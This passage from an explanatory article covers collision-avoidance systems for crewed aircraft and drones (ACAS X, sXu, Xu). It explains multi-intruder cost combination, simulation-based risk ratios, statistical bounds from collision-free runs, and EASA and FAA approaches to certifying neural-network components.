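The designers of ACAS X instead look up each intruder separately and combine the costs. Suppose the lookups for two intruders return these values:

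| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Intruder 2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Larger of the two | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Adding the costs favours a climb, even though climbing is risky because of intruder 1. Comparing each action's larger cost favours a descent. Adding also counts the alerting penalty once for each intruder, which can delay the alert. To keep distant aircraft from influencing the choice, the designers count an intruder only if it would trigger an alert on its own. As a result, the system never alerts earlier for two intruders than it would for one, although an aircraft with one intruder above and another below may need to act sooner.

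The single-intruder proof also does not extend to encounters where costs are combined this way. Irfan and colleagues assume that the drone follows the advisory chosen for the one intruder present. With two intruders, the system may choose an advisory that it would not have chosen for either one alone, so two separate proofs do not cover it. A direct proof on the fine grid would need (34.6 million)², or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵, cells.

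If the intruders also carry collision-avoidance systems, the aircraft have to coordinate. According to Riedel, they do this in pairs, however many are involved. An aircraft that decides to descend tells the other not to pass below it, and if the two disagree, the one with the lower address can overrule the other. In simulations, two equipped aircraft that did not coordinate were at greater risk than an equipped aircraft meeting an unequipped one. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, for example, air traffic control told one crew to descend while the collision-avoidance systems told that crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

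ACAS sXu avoids the problem by making the drone always give way to crewed aircraft. The drone may not carry a transponder or broadcast its position, and the standard assumes that other pilots cannot see it, so only the drone should manoeuvre. This arrangement does not work when two small drones meet. DO-396 defines a near-collision between them as passing within 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically, but avoiding one is not a firm requirement. Riedel describes the proposals for coordinating drones as a broad draft with no concrete guidance.

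### Simulated encounters and risk ratios

Developers need realistic encounters to test a collision-avoidance system. Researchers record air traffic over long periods, pick out the conflicts and fit a statistical model that can generate new ones. The developers then simulate each generated encounter with and without the system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If 1,000 out of a million encounters end in a near-collision without the system and 100 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. Some of those 100 may be induced, meaning that the aircraft would have passed safely without the system.

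Regulators set limits on these ratios, and showing that a system meets those limits typically takes millions of simulated encounters. Flight tests can't cover that many cases. Riedel explains that their role is to check that the simulation behaves like the real system.

During the development of ACAS X for crewed aircraft, engineers also simulated encounters between three aircraft, starting from a set of 500,000. When all three were equipped, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.072, compared with 0.084 for TCAS, the older system on airliners. When only two were equipped, ACAS X again had the lower overall risk but induced about 43% more near-collisions than TCAS. In many of these, an aircraft avoided its equipped neighbour by manoeuvring towards the unequipped one, which a test with only two aircraft could not have revealed.

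The main advantage of simulation is that it can include almost anything, such as a neural network of any size. Each additional aircraft adds its own flight path and computations to a run instead of multiplying the number of cases to check. In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a photorealistic simulator to test how an air taxi lands by camera. They could repeat the same landing under controlled conditions, which would be expensive and risky with a full-sized aircraft. They also note that software may perform worse in reality than in a simulator, because simulators simplify sensors and physics.

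### What a million safe encounters establish

Suppose a system goes through N independent simulated encounters without a collision. If the true probability of a collision is p per encounter, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

A million encounters without a collision support the claim that fewer than 3 in a million end in a collision. Supporting a limit of one in a billion would take three billion encounters without a collision.

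A bound of this kind can be correct even when the network has a real flaw. Bak and Tran's lower average for ACAS Xu is 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. At that rate, about 93% of batches of that size would contain no collisions, and each of those batches would give an upper bound of 2 in a million. The true rate, about 1 in 20 million, would be below that bound, but the network would still steer some aircraft into a collision.

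Encounters between several aircraft make the problem worse because they are rare in ordinary traffic. If one encounter in a thousand involves a third aircraft, a million encounters include about a thousand of these. Even if none of them ends in a collision, the upper bound on their collision rate is 3 in 1,000, which is a thousand times weaker than the bound for all encounters. The sample might contain no encounters with four aircraft.

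Developers can generate three-aircraft encounters deliberately, as the ACAS X engineers did. They can also use rare-event methods, which copy the simulation runs in which aircraft come close and continue the copies from that point, so less computing time goes into uneventful flights. Researchers have tried this on simulated drone and air-taxi traffic in an urban area south of Paris. Both approaches help with the shortage of samples, but neither corrects an inaccurate traffic model. Models fitted to recordings of today's aircraft contain little information about how dozens of drones would react to one another.

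The behaviour of pilots and sensors is another source of error. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, notes that validation studies have considered sensor errors and differences between pilots only to a limited extent. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) found simulated encounters in which drones with ACAS Xu swing back and forth and never pass each other. This depends on the geometry of the encounter and on how the model represents the remote pilots.

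### How many aircraft may share an area

Many countries have adopted a framework that gives each drone operation an air risk class from a to d, based on the traffic density in its airspace. From class b upwards, the operator must have some way to detect and avoid other aircraft. Operators may use ACAS sXu for this in classes b and c but not in d, where a drone is likely to meet airliners. The classes mainly reflect the danger to crewed aircraft, so they do not determine how many drones a proof would have to cover. The EU has also created U-space, airspace with its own traffic management for drones, but in early 2025 Riedel found no standards for collision avoidance there.

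As airspace fills up, encounters among three aircraft should increase faster than encounters between two, even if traffic management reduces both by separating routes. Going from ten drones to a hundred in the same area raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950 and the number of groups of three from 120 to 161,700. If the drones fly independently, there are about 110 times as many opportunities for two to meet and about 1,350 times as many for three. The ACAS X simulations included at most three aircraft, and the VerticalCAS proofs covered only two.

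### What EASA and the FAA ask of learned components

Certification standards for aviation software assume that engineers write down what the software should do and trace each requirement to the code. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers cannot trace requirements to its weights. Ordinary measures of test coverage also become meaningless, because a single input exercises almost every neuron.

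The European regulator, EASA, has a concept called learning assurance, which extends the usual checks to the training data and the training process. Aviation grades components from level A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those with no effect on safety. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA will at first accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if they learn from labelled examples before entering service. A network that chooses collision-avoidance advisories might well fall into one of the excluded levels.

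EASA regards formal methods as possible evidence but does not require them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring them, along with run-time monitors and automatically generated tests, as an acceptable way to meet its objectives. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help to assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with its intended behaviour for some certification objectives. The study does not recommend any particular method or tool.

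Regulators are still developing the rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations without a human present.

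In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it has in mind, including verification, robustness testing, data quality and monitoring in service. The paper does not mention formal methods. It also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, such as whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. None of these questions concerns interactions between several AI-based systems.

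The US regulator, the FAA, works from individual applications. Under its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), developers use existing safety requirements unless these prove inadequate, and start with lower-risk uses. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, whose behaviour stays fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the roadmap does not yet prescribe detailed certification rules, so it does not require formal proof.

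The first case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. It is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would be enough for it. More generally, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them. A proof of local robustness, like the one Irfan and colleagues attempted, could be evidence of low sensitivity.

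More critical functions are still a research topic. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) build a safety argument for a hypothetical level A system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They argue that existing standards may not be adequate for machine learning. Their alternative, which the FAA and NASA are considering, is to show that a product has three "Overarching Properties": its defined behaviour is what its users need, it implements that behaviour correctly, and any additional behaviour is harmless. The FAA sponsored the report but does not treat it as policy.

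SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were drafting a joint standard that could bring the two regulators closer together, and aimed to publish it in June 2026. Its first version covers only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B.
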